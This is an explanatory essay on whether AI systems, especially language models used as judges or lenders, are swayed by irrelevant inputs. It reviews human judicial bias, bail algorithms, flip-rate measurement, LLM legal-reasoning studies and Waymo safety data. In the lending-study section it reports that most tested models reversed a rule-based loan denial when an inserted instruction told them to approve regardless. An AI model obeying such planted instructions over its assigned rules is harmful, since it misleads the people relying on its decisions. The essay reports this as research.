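# Are AI systems free of distraction? The evidence on irrelevant inputs

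## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work people associate with human judgment, such as recognising the object in a photograph, estimating the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, or answering a question asked in ordinary language. Each takes an input and returns an output, and the input nearly always contains more than the task needs. A photograph of a cow also shows the field behind it, and a court file includes a name and a typeface along with the facts of the case. An *irrelevant input* is a part of the input that should not affect the output. A *distractor* is irrelevant text or an irrelevant object that someone adds to the input, by accident or on purpose.

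Irrelevant things sway people, and many hope that machines will be steadier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a strong version of this case in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022). He writes that human judgments suffer from *bias*, a systematic error in one direction, and from *noise*, unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. He argues that algorithms eliminate noise, and that they can reduce or even remove cognitive bias because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. More recently, similar hopes have been raised for *agents*, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. Today an agent is often a language model (a program that reads and writes text) with access to tools. In *An AI Agent Never Gets Bored*, a November 2026 interview from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, the researcher Marcel Binz says that agents make fewer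 mistakes than people on tedious work such as harmonising data from different experiments. A person may be only half focused, he says, while the agent "never gets bored" and will check everything five times if necessary. He adds that glitches still happen and that someone has to check the results.

It is easy to run three claims together here:

- AI systems have no lapses from fatigue or boredom.
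- AI systems are free of noise and bias.
- AI systems respond to nothing but the *stated objective*, the goal that their designers or users put into words.

Binz makes the claim about boredom, and Sunstein makes a qualified version of the claim about noise and bias. Neither makes the claim about the stated objective, which is the one that matters most for irrelevant inputs. Sunstein's caveats count against it. He says that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has shaped their inputs or the outcome they predict. In a post for Oxford Law Blogs, *Algorithms, Correcting Biases*, he also grants that designers could build algorithms that display cognitive biases.

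A system that never tires can still be distracted. Fatigue changes how a system performs over time, whereas distraction occurs when irrelevant parts of the input affect the output. A bathroom scale doesn't tire, for example, but it weighs a person's boots along with the person every time.

### The human baseline

Machines do have an advantage over people when it comes to fatigue. During the Second World War, the psychologist Mackworth found that radar operators watching for faint signals detected fewer of them as a long watch went on. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) reviews later research. Even highly trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within ten minutes of continuous watching, and experience does not protect them. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some treat attention as a limited resource that runs down with use, which fits the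 decline but not how quickly a short break restores performance. Others think monotony makes responses automatic, which does not explain lapses in tasks too engaging to become automatic. Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for humans in principle, a stronger claim than most of this evidence requires. Their more modest practical advice is to leave routine monitoring to automated systems and keep people for work that requires an understanding of context.

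Irrelevant circumstances also seem to affect human decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, collect examples from American courts. Eren and Mocan found that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly, with a larger effect among judges who had studied there. Heyes and Saberian found that a 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made an immigration judge 7 per cent less likely to rule for the applicant.

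The most famous example is weaker than its fame suggests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reports on experienced judges who ruled on parole requests in Israel. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. According to the abstract, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Many readers concluded that judges are harsher when they are hungry.

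Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order of the cases was not random. They argued that the panel finished all the cases from one prison before it took a break and heard prisoners without a lawyer at the end of each session, so the late applicants may have had worse prospects. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) rejected the objection in *Reply to Weinshall-Margel and Shapard* and maintained that the effect persists. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimates the size of the effect. Scheduling could account for part of it. If favourable rulings take longer than refusals, and a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases before lunch will mostly be refusals even if the judge is neither hungry nor tired.

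Hunger may still have some small effect, but the dispute makes the fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero a poor basis for comparing judges with machines. The irrelevant circumstance (the time since the last meal) may have changed together with relevant ones (who had a lawyer, how long the case would take). An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the case fixed. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants ruled on two applications, one in a scenario labelled "MS" and one in a scenario about depression. They generally found the MS application acceptable when they saw it first, but tended to refuse it when they had already decided the depression case. Their rulings on the depression case hardly varied with its position. Since the facts of the MS application stayed the same, its place in the sequence must account for the difference.

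### What the bail studies support

Sunstein's confidence rests largely on research into bail. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant will flee or, in most states, commit another crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, built a statistical model to predict the probability that a defendant, if released, would fail to appear in court. They had records of 758,027 defendants in New York City who faced a release decision between 2008 and 2013. The model used information that judges also had, chiefly the current charge and the prior criminal record, including earlier failures to appear. Age was the only demographic input.

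Judges and model disagreed most at the dangerous end. The model put the risk for its riskiest 1 per cent of defendants at 62.6 per cent, and judges released nearly half of that group. Of those released, 56.3 per cent did fail to appear. In a policy simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut failures to appear by about 25 per cent with no more people in jail, or cut the number of people in jail by about 42 per cent with no more failures. (The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in its New York results, which makes Sunstein's talk of thousands of preventable crimes sound more dramatic than the measure behind it, although the simulated reductions extended to violent crime too.)

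These figures are uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released, and then checked the result another way. Cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If strict judges differ only in jailing people at a lower level of risk, the extra people they jail should come from the top of the risk ranking. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth. All of these additional defendants could have come from the riskiest 12 per cent, but only a third did.

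Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict what a judge would decide, then simulated releases in the order of its predictions. The model outperformed the real judges by a wide margin. The judges' departures from their own usual pattern, or noise, therefore made their predictions worse overall, whether the cause was mood or a defendant's appearance. There is also evidence of bias. Sunstein's *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture text for the Blog of the APA, stresses that judges give the current charge too much weight, so they treat a high-risk defendant with a minor charge as safe. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

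So the bail research gives good support to the limited claim that a formula with a fixed list of inputs can beat experienced judges on a narrow prediction task, partly because it is, in Sunstein's words, "not at all noisy". Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that such a formula is built so that the same values always produce the same risk score. Its advantage does not come mainly from advanced technique, since a standard logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, also improved on the judges, though by less.

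However, consistency doesn't make a tool accurate or fair, because a badly built formula repeats its error in every case without random variation. In their review of the tools that American courts use, Ludwig and Mullainathan find many that are no more accurate than judges, and some whose errors fall unequally on different racial groups. They blame poor construction, which they think designers can fix.

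Research on faces shows why the bail model seems unaffected by defendants' appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict judges' jailing decisions using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in those decisions. Detention rates in the top and bottom quarters of its predictions differed by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Controlling for age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied made little difference. Volunteers who compared artificially altered faces helped the researchers identify two of the features involved. Judges more often released defendants who looked well groomed, and those with fuller faces.

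The researchers say they have not shown that faces cause the decisions. In a laboratory experiment, they randomly altered mug shots and had people play the judge. Participants chose detention more often for the less groomed and thinner faces. This makes a causal effect more plausible but does not establish one in real courts.

The two models teach us at least as much about distraction as the judges do. The bail model ignored faces because its designers gave it none. The mug-shot model, also built with machine learning, extracted a great deal from faces because pixels were its only input. This was appropriate, since its task was to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. The bail model's protection came from the list of inputs people had chosen, and adding the photograph to that list would remove the protection.

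A language model has no such list. It works on text that software has cut into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and its *context* is all the text it has available when it answers. If it is given a case file, the context will include the charge and the prior record, but also the defendant's name, the tone of the police report, a remark by the clerk and the order of the pages. All of it enters the computation. Training may leave some of it with no effect on the answer, but no one can establish that by inspecting the design, as one can with a formula of six or ten variables. Sunstein's argument about bail therefore does not automatically apply to language models, including those that people now put in the position of judges.

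### From a stated objective to learned behaviour

Whether an irrelevant input affects a trained system depends on how training works. The training method in the bail study is simple enough to follow in full.

The researchers begin with past cases. For each one they have the inputs, *x*, and the outcome, *y*, with *y* = 1 if the defendant failed to appear and *y* = 0 otherwise. They then choose a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. If the model gives a probability *m*(*x*) of failure to appear, the loss in the bail study is

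L = −[ *y* log *m*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *m*(*x*)) ].

If a defendant failed to appear, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss. A training program adjusts the model to reduce the total loss on past cases. If the model is flexible enough, it will also fit chance patterns in the sample, which is called overfitting. The researchers therefore hold some cases back from training and choose the level of complexity that predicts those cases best. They then stop adjusting the model and apply it to new defendants.

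The *stated objective*, the *training signal* and the *learned behaviour* are separate here, though ordinary speech merges them. The stated objective might be "jail only those who would otherwise flee". The training signal is the quantity that training raises or lowers, here the loss on recorded outcomes. The learned behaviour is what the finished model does with the inputs it receives, including inputs unlike any in the records. Training adjusts the model according to the training signal alone. The stated objective influences the model through people's choice of data and loss.

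The training signal can depart from the stated objective even when everyone works carefully. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two ways this happens in court. The first is what they call omitted payoff bias. A sentence should reflect remorse, culpability and a sense of just deserts as well as the risk of reoffending, so a tool that predicts only reoffending leaves out much of what the judge has to weigh. This is less of a problem for bail, where the decision depends mostly on a prediction, which is one reason researchers chose to study bail. The second is missing outcomes. Records of failure to appear exist only for defendants whom a judge released, and earlier judges may have had reasons for their choices that never entered the data.

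Learned behaviour can also depart from the training signal. Suppose one courthouse stamps its files with a blue code, and its defendants have turned up reliably for years because it is next to a railway station. A model with the code among its inputs will lower its loss by treating blue as a sign that a defendant will turn up. The code is then a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Held-back cases will not expose the problem, because they come from the same courthouses and blue predicts attendance there too. The error appears only when another city adopts the model and stamps its most serious files blue. Training favours any input that improves prediction on the records, because the loss has no term for whether the input is relevant.

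Users of a language model write their objective ("assess flight risk only") into the context, as text alongside the name and the clerk's remark. How closely the answer follows that objective depends on training. The claim that an AI system responds only to the stated objective is therefore a prediction about learned behaviour, which can be measured.

### Invariance and the flip rate

To measure it, divide the input into the relevant facts, *x*, and the irrelevant matter, *n*, and let *f* be the system. The system shows *invariance* if

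*f*(*x*, *n*) = *f*(*x*, *n*′)

for the same facts *x* and any two versions *n* and *n*′ of the irrelevant matter. This notation also keeps the three claims apart. To look for fatigue, compare the output for one input at the start and at the end of a long session. To look for noise, run one input several times under the same conditions. To look for distraction, hold *x* fixed and change *n*. A system can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

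Someone has to decide what belongs in *n*, and the answer can depend on the law. Bail judges in New York must consider only the risk of flight, while those in most states also consider danger to the public. A fact that bears only on danger is therefore irrelevant in New York but relevant in most other states. A system can also satisfy the equation and still decide badly, as a program that jails everyone would, so a good test includes changes to *x* that should alter the decision. Testing can refute invariance with a single pair of inputs but can never prove it, because there is always some *n* that nobody has tried.

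The usual summary figure is the *flip rate*, the share of paired cases in which the decision changes when only irrelevant input changes. Suppose a language model recommends jail or release in 200 case files. Each file has two versions, identical except that one includes a clerk's note that the courtroom heating has failed. The researchers run the model once on each version, and its recommendations differ in 36 of the 200 pairs, so the flip rate is 36/200, or 18 per cent.

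For a fixed formula, that would settle the matter, since only the note could have caused the changes. But language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so identical runs can disagree. If a model recommends jail with probability 0.9 in every file, with or without the note, two independent runs will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. On average, that is 36 pairs in 200, all due to chance. A report that attributed these disagreements to the note would wrongly conclude that broken heating changes nearly one decision in five.

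It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and miss a real effect. Suppose the note lowers the probability of jail from *p* = 0.9 to *q* = 0.7. Pairs in which only one member has the note disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Identical pairs disagree 18 per cent of the time without the note and 42 per cent of the time with it, an average of 30 per cent. A 20-point drop in the probability of jail therefore adds only 4 percentage points to the flip rate. In general, the excess over the average for identical pairs equals (*p* − *q*)².

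It is therefore better to estimate *p* and *q* directly by running each version many times. With 20 runs of each version of a single file, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from chance alone) is about 12 percentage points, too large for a 20-point shift to be strong evidence of an effect. With 100 runs of each, it falls to about 5.5 points, and the shift is more than three and a half times that. Researchers who cannot do that many runs per file can pool results over many files if they also record the direction of each change. If the note pushes some decisions towards jail and as many others towards release, the average difference will be close to zero even though the note affected every case.

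## Legal and lending decisions: facts that sway people

Some of the best evidence that a language model can ignore irrelevant facts that sway people comes from experiments first designed for judges. These experiments change an irrelevant part of a case and keep the rest fixed, which the Israeli parole study did not do.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a lightly modified war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs centred on one easily understood issue of law, and each judge had 55 minutes. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the lower court's decision and whether the file portrayed the defendant more or less sympathetically, and gave each judge one of the four combinations. Judges deciding a question of law should weigh precedent and disregard the defendant's personal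 qualities.

Law professors predicted that precedent would have the larger effect, but it had no detectable effect. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn tested only 32 judges, about eight for each combination of defendant and precedent, and deliberately made the precedent weak, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. The finding on sympathy has more support from other research. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and field studies and concluded that judges rule more favourably for sympathetic litigants.

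In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the same appeal that, by their count, 31 judges had decided in the original experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not. The judges had shown the reverse pattern, while a group of students in the same experiment had shown one similar to the model's. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a "formalist", meaning that it decides by the legal rules alone.

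Posner suggested a reason in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He argued that models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. The 2016 experiment fits this account, since the judges who were swayed by sympathy did not mention it in their reasons. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would often see rulings justified by precedent and hardly ever by sympathy. But the GPT-4o experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from others, and it covers only one model and one appeal. Running GPT-4o on that appeal many times shows how consistently it decides that appeal, not how language models decide cases in general.

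### What the 52 per cent covers

In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared OpenAI's newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100 per cent of cases and the judges in 52 per cent. The design of the experiment suggests that this gap does not measure how far human weakness distorts judgment.

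The judges' figures come from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024), which used a fictitious case about a car accident. The judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Wyoming has a firm rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived. The two doctrines therefore pointed to different states. The researchers also varied which state was the site of the accident and which was the parties' home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

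The 52 per cent appears to pool the two courts. The fullest press account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, gives the judges' overall rate as a little over half, close to a coin toss, before breaking it down by court. Judges could get a pooled score near 50 per cent without guessing. A judge who applied the place-of-accident rule everywhere would be right in every Wyoming file and wrong in every South Dakota file, and would score 50 per cent. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who were supposed to apply the newer standard did tend to decide by the older rule. This can't fully explain the figure, because decisions in cases where the older rule did apply were also less predictable than the researchers expected.

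Some of the "errors" may also have been deliberate. A standard leaves the judge some discretion, and according to Computertrends, Posner and Saran accept that judges who appear inconsistent may be trying to avoid a ruling that seems morally or socially wrong. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages.

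The comparison shows no advantage for GPT-5 in resisting distraction. GPT-5 did not favour the sympathetic party, but Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that the judges did either. The gap between 100 and 52 per cent reflects how often GPT-5 and the judges followed the law as the researchers read it. The judges' result also weakens the earlier comparison, because sympathy seemed to have a large effect on 32 judges in a war-crimes appeal, but no such effect appeared among 61 judges in an accident case.

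A perfect score is not typical of language models either. Of the six others that Computertrends lists, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50 per cent, no better than a program that applied one doctrine in both states.

### A hardship story and a credit score

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested more broadly whether emotional stories change decisions that a rule should settle. They wrote nine scenarios, three each in lending, university grade appeals and emergency triage, all with explicit rules and one correct decision.

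In one of the lending scenarios, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny. The researchers prepared three kinds of file:

- an emotional file, which adds a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger;
- a neutral file, which adds a passage on something unrelated, such as a botanical garden, within 10 per cent of the same length;
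- an evidence file, in which the score is 700, so that the correct decision is to approve.

The neutral file controls for length, since any story makes the prompt longer and that alone might alter the answer. In the notation of the previous section, the emotional and neutral files have the same *x* and different *n*. The evidence file has a different *x*, which tests whether the model still responds to relevant facts. The nine scenarios, written at three levels of emotional intensity and in two styles, yielded 162 prompts. Chun and Elkins gave them to eight models, from GPT-5 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 down to small open models such as Mistral-7B, and planned 20 runs of each prompt.

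Across 14,618 responses, the rate of favourable decisions differed between emotional and neutral files by 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. Mistral-7B was the only model whose interval excluded zero, and it refused people with sad stories more often. That result is doubtful, because Mistral-7B failed to return a usable answer more often on neutral files than on emotional ones.

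Chun and Elkins also report the result as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

The arcsine stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points matter more. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent gives an *h* of about 0.25, while a rise from 50 to 54 per cent gives only 0.08. Chun and Elkins put the *h* of framing effects in people between 0.3 and 0.8. If half the applicants would normally succeed, an *h* of 0.3 would raise the success rate to about 65 per cent, and an *h* of 0.8 would raise it to about 86 per cent. The models' *h* was 0.003, which would raise the rate to 50.15 per cent.

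The decision flipped in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9 per cent). About 45 per cent of the flips were towards the favourable decision and 55 per cent away from it. Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to random sampling of tokens. Stories are unlikely to have had large opposite effects that cancelled out across scenarios, because the interval for each of the nine scenarios includes zero. Six of the models gave the same near-zero result in a separate run with random sampling turned off.

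In the evidence files, the models made the correct new decision 82.2 per cent of the time overall. The rate was between 97 and 100 per cent in lending and triage, but 44.1 and 55.3 per cent in two of the grade appeals, where the rules on acceptable documents left more room for interpretation. A model that often fails to respond to new evidence deserves less credit for ignoring a story, so the lending and triage results are more convincing.

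The original prompts told the models that the stories were inadmissible, so the models may have only been following instructions. Chun and Elkins removed those instructions, and the effect remained negligible. They also moved the story into the facts of the case, as a statement by the applicant. Favourable decisions then rose by 2.3 points, though the interval again included zero. The models did process the stories. In more than half of the responses to emotional files, the list of facts to ignore contained words such as "hardship" or "distress". DeepSeek R1, a *reasoning model* (a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer), mentioned the story and explicitly rejected it in every trace for the emotional files.

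Chun and Elkins describe the effect as roughly 100 times smaller than in people, but the human figures come from earlier studies of other tasks. The closest parallel they offer is a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which mock jurors heard inadmissible evidence and then had to disregard it. Those jurors had to weigh a contested story, whereas the loan decision only requires comparing 672 with 680. A loan officer with the same checklist might well refuse the same applicant, so the ratio reflects the difference between tasks as well as any difference between people and models.

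When Chun and Elkins inserted a bare instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight models complied and reversed their decisions. The models' robustness probably comes from their training to follow instructions, and this weakness may too. A model without that training failed to keep to its assigned role 68.3 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for the trained models. A rule about credit scores is an instruction, and if the models refuse the applicant with a score of 672 because they follow instructions well, it is not surprising that another instruction can undo the refusal. Chun and Elkins say they cannot tell which stage of training is responsible.

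### Skilled advocates and unstable answers

Most disputes that reach an appeal court have no cutoff like the 680 threshold, and in those disputes the evidence suggests that irrelevant facts do sway the models.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They had four language models of varying quality write arguments for both sides of each case. Other models then judged the cases, each given the facts and one set of arguments per side. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should cancel out over many trials. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time.

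Suttle reports the results in *Judge Dread?* (2026), an article for the Law Society of Ireland. The researchers repeated the procedure 24,000 times with 20 models or model set-ups as judges, and the stronger advocate had a statistically significant advantage with all of them. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, the figure ranged from 63 per cent to over 90 per cent, depending on the judge. Suttle worries about access to justice, since a party that can afford better arguments would have an advantage whatever the merits of its case.

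The advocate's skill is partly relevant, though. Judges have a duty to hear both sides, which is pointless unless the arguments can change the decision. A strong advocate may win because she found a good legal point that the weak one missed, and a judge ought to respond to that. Suttle and Lillis therefore do not treat a rate of zero as the ideal. They want a judge who is open to persuasion but not unduly so, and nobody has established what the right rate would be. Suttle also points out that there is no human comparison, because that would require experiments on judges. A rate of 63 per cent could be a sensible response to better arguments, but a rate over 90 per cent is hard to defend in cases chosen because competent judges had split on them.

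Models are also *noisy* on this kind of case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2026) asked models to decide split US appeals and, according to Suttle's summary, the same model often reached different conclusions from the same facts and law. Sunstein's claim that algorithms are noiseless therefore does not hold for language models. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) likewise found models' interpretations of legal text unstable and inconsistent with human judgments. Such noise would inflate any flip rate measured on these models.

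### Evidence order, victims and prestige

The order in which a court hears the same evidence should not affect the verdict. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects GPT models' judgments, using simplified criminal cases from an earlier experiment on people. They varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the model had to give a provisional judgment of guilt before the final one. The order of the evidence reliably changed GPT-4o's judgments. Giving a provisional judgment also affected them, but not in the same pattern as in people. The newer GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Rewriting the prompts to follow current recommendations for reducing bias had only limited and inconsistent success.

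GPT-4o was formalist in Posner and Saran's experiment and ignored the sympathetic defendant, but it was still swayed by an influence that most people would consider even less relevant. A model's resistance to one kind of irrelevant input is not evidence that it resists other kinds.

Liu (2026) examined two further effects in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*. The *virtuous victim effect* is a tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The *halo effect* is a tendency to let one favourable trait, here prestige, influence an unrelated judgment. Liu adapted scenarios from published studies, altered the details so that the models could not just recall the originals, and changed one feature at a time. The table shows how much each change shifted the answer on average, for the human benchmark and for the models that answered.

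| Feature changed | People | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad instead of returning it (moral character of the student, 9-point scale) | +0.5 points | +0.5 to +1.9 points |
| The employer sued for discrimination is prestigious (compensation) | 3 times as much | 1.57 to 3.02 times as much |
| The embezzler is a doctor instead of a receptionist (sentence) | +0.67 years | −0.27 to +1.07 years |
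| The expert witness is from Ohio State instead of Yale (likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +1.5 points | +0.1 to +0.6 points |

Sympathy for victims affected the models' answers at least as much as it affects people's, and prestige generally affected them less. But the study was small, with at most ten valid answers per prompt, and the answers varied widely. One model's compensation awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Chance may therefore account for much of the difference between two averages.

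Liu also reports that no model rated an assault victim lower for having at first consented to intimacy, whereas people tend to do so. The data hardly allow a test of this. Three of the five models gave no usable answer for the victim who had never consented, and the other two gave both victims the maximum score, so no difference could show.

Also, prestige may have been relevant in some rows of the table. For example, employees of a prestigious firm may have lost higher salaries. A doctor who steals from patients has abused a position of trust, which a court could reasonably treat as making the crime worse.

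### Irrelevant according to which norm?

Whether sympathy is irrelevant is also disputed, and this is the most serious objection to counting the formalist results as a success. Calling a fact irrelevant assumes a standard for what ought to affect the decision, and people disagree about that standard for judges. GPT-4o did better than the judges in the war-crimes appeal if judges should only apply the rules, but it left out part of the job if they should also temper the rules with fairness to the people in front of them. Posner and Saran raise this doubt about their own experiment, noting that most people would not consider the students GPT-4o resembled qualified to be judges. A Washington Post article, which the Law School excerpts in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says that the judges' behaviour shows either fallibility or "superior wisdom".

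The case for discretion is that no rule foresees every situation, so someone has to notice when a rule produces an unintended result. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) goes further and argues that using language models as judges is politically illegitimate because it removes the possibility of human discretion.

That is a good argument for letting judges consider unusual circumstances, but a weaker one for letting them favour defendants they find sympathetic. The appeal in the 2016 experiment concerned a point of law, where the defendant's character should matter much less than at sentencing. The judges could have said so if they thought it relevant, but their written reasons left it out. Sympathy can also depend on things that are irrelevant under any theory of justice, such as the grooming that seemed to help defendants in the mug-shot research. A reasonable test is whether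 a judge would openly give the consideration as a reason for the decision. "The legislature never foresaw this case" passes this test, but "he looked respectable" does not. The order of the evidence also fails, so the findings of Bessis and colleagues count against the models under any plausible norm.

In lending, a fact's relevance depends on the decision the lender has to make. A hardship letter is irrelevant to whether a score of 672 meets a threshold of 680, but it may be the main evidence if the lender also runs a relief scheme for borrowers in difficulty. Chun and Elkins excluded rules with broad waivers or rebuttable presumptions when they extended their test to immigration cases, because a story could properly alter the legal analysis under those rules. In the five remaining scenarios, stories raised favourable decisions by 0.8 points, a small but statistically detectable amount.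 We can therefore learn little from this result about cases in which the law allows for mercy.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied cases in which following a rule conflicts with doing justice. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what a judge would do, reduced this tendency only somewhat. The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. This is compatible with the instability that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, since a model can vary less than a group of people and still change its answer on the hardest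 appeals.

So which facts count depends largely on the instruction to the model. When nobody specifies a norm, the norm applied may depend on which model is used. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems on a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a promise when a more profitable opportunity comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Both systems were very consistent, but a client who asked one would usually get the opposite advice from a client who asked the other.

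## Driverless cars and the distracted human driver

The most public claim that machines don't get distracted is about driving. Waymo, an Alphabet-owned company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its technology "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted". Its cars do all the driving under certain conditions, with no human supervising.

Software doesn't drink or need sleep, but whether it can be distracted is a harder question, because the word has a different meaning in road safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts drivers as distracted when they divert their attention from driving to another activity, such as texting, eating or adjusting the radio. The danger is mainly that they miss something relevant, like the brake lights ahead. This differs from distraction by an irrelevant input, but the two meanings overlap in one of NHTSA's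 categories, which covers drivers distracted by something outside the car, such as an electronic billboard. A driverless car doesn't use a phone, but its cameras still record irrelevant things like billboards.

NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) counts 3,208 deaths in crashes that involved a distracted driver, or 8 per cent of all US road deaths that year. This is probably too low, because it relies on police reports and some police forms have no field for distraction. NHTSA also cites an estimate, based on observing people as they drove, that distraction played a part in 29 per cent of all crashes in 2019 and led to 10,546 deaths.

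### 271 million miles without a driver

The newest crash comparison comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

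| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from a simple calculation on those counts, which treats the benchmark as exact and the crashes as independent.

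The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell from an expected 404 to 15, and single-vehicle injury crashes fell from 72 to 2. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88. An earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found a 96 per cent reduction in injury crashes at intersections (interval 87 to 99 per cent) and no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

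Waymo's researchers calculated the human benchmark by dividing the crashes in police records by estimates of the miles people drove. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because people fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, the researchers raised the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. They did not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

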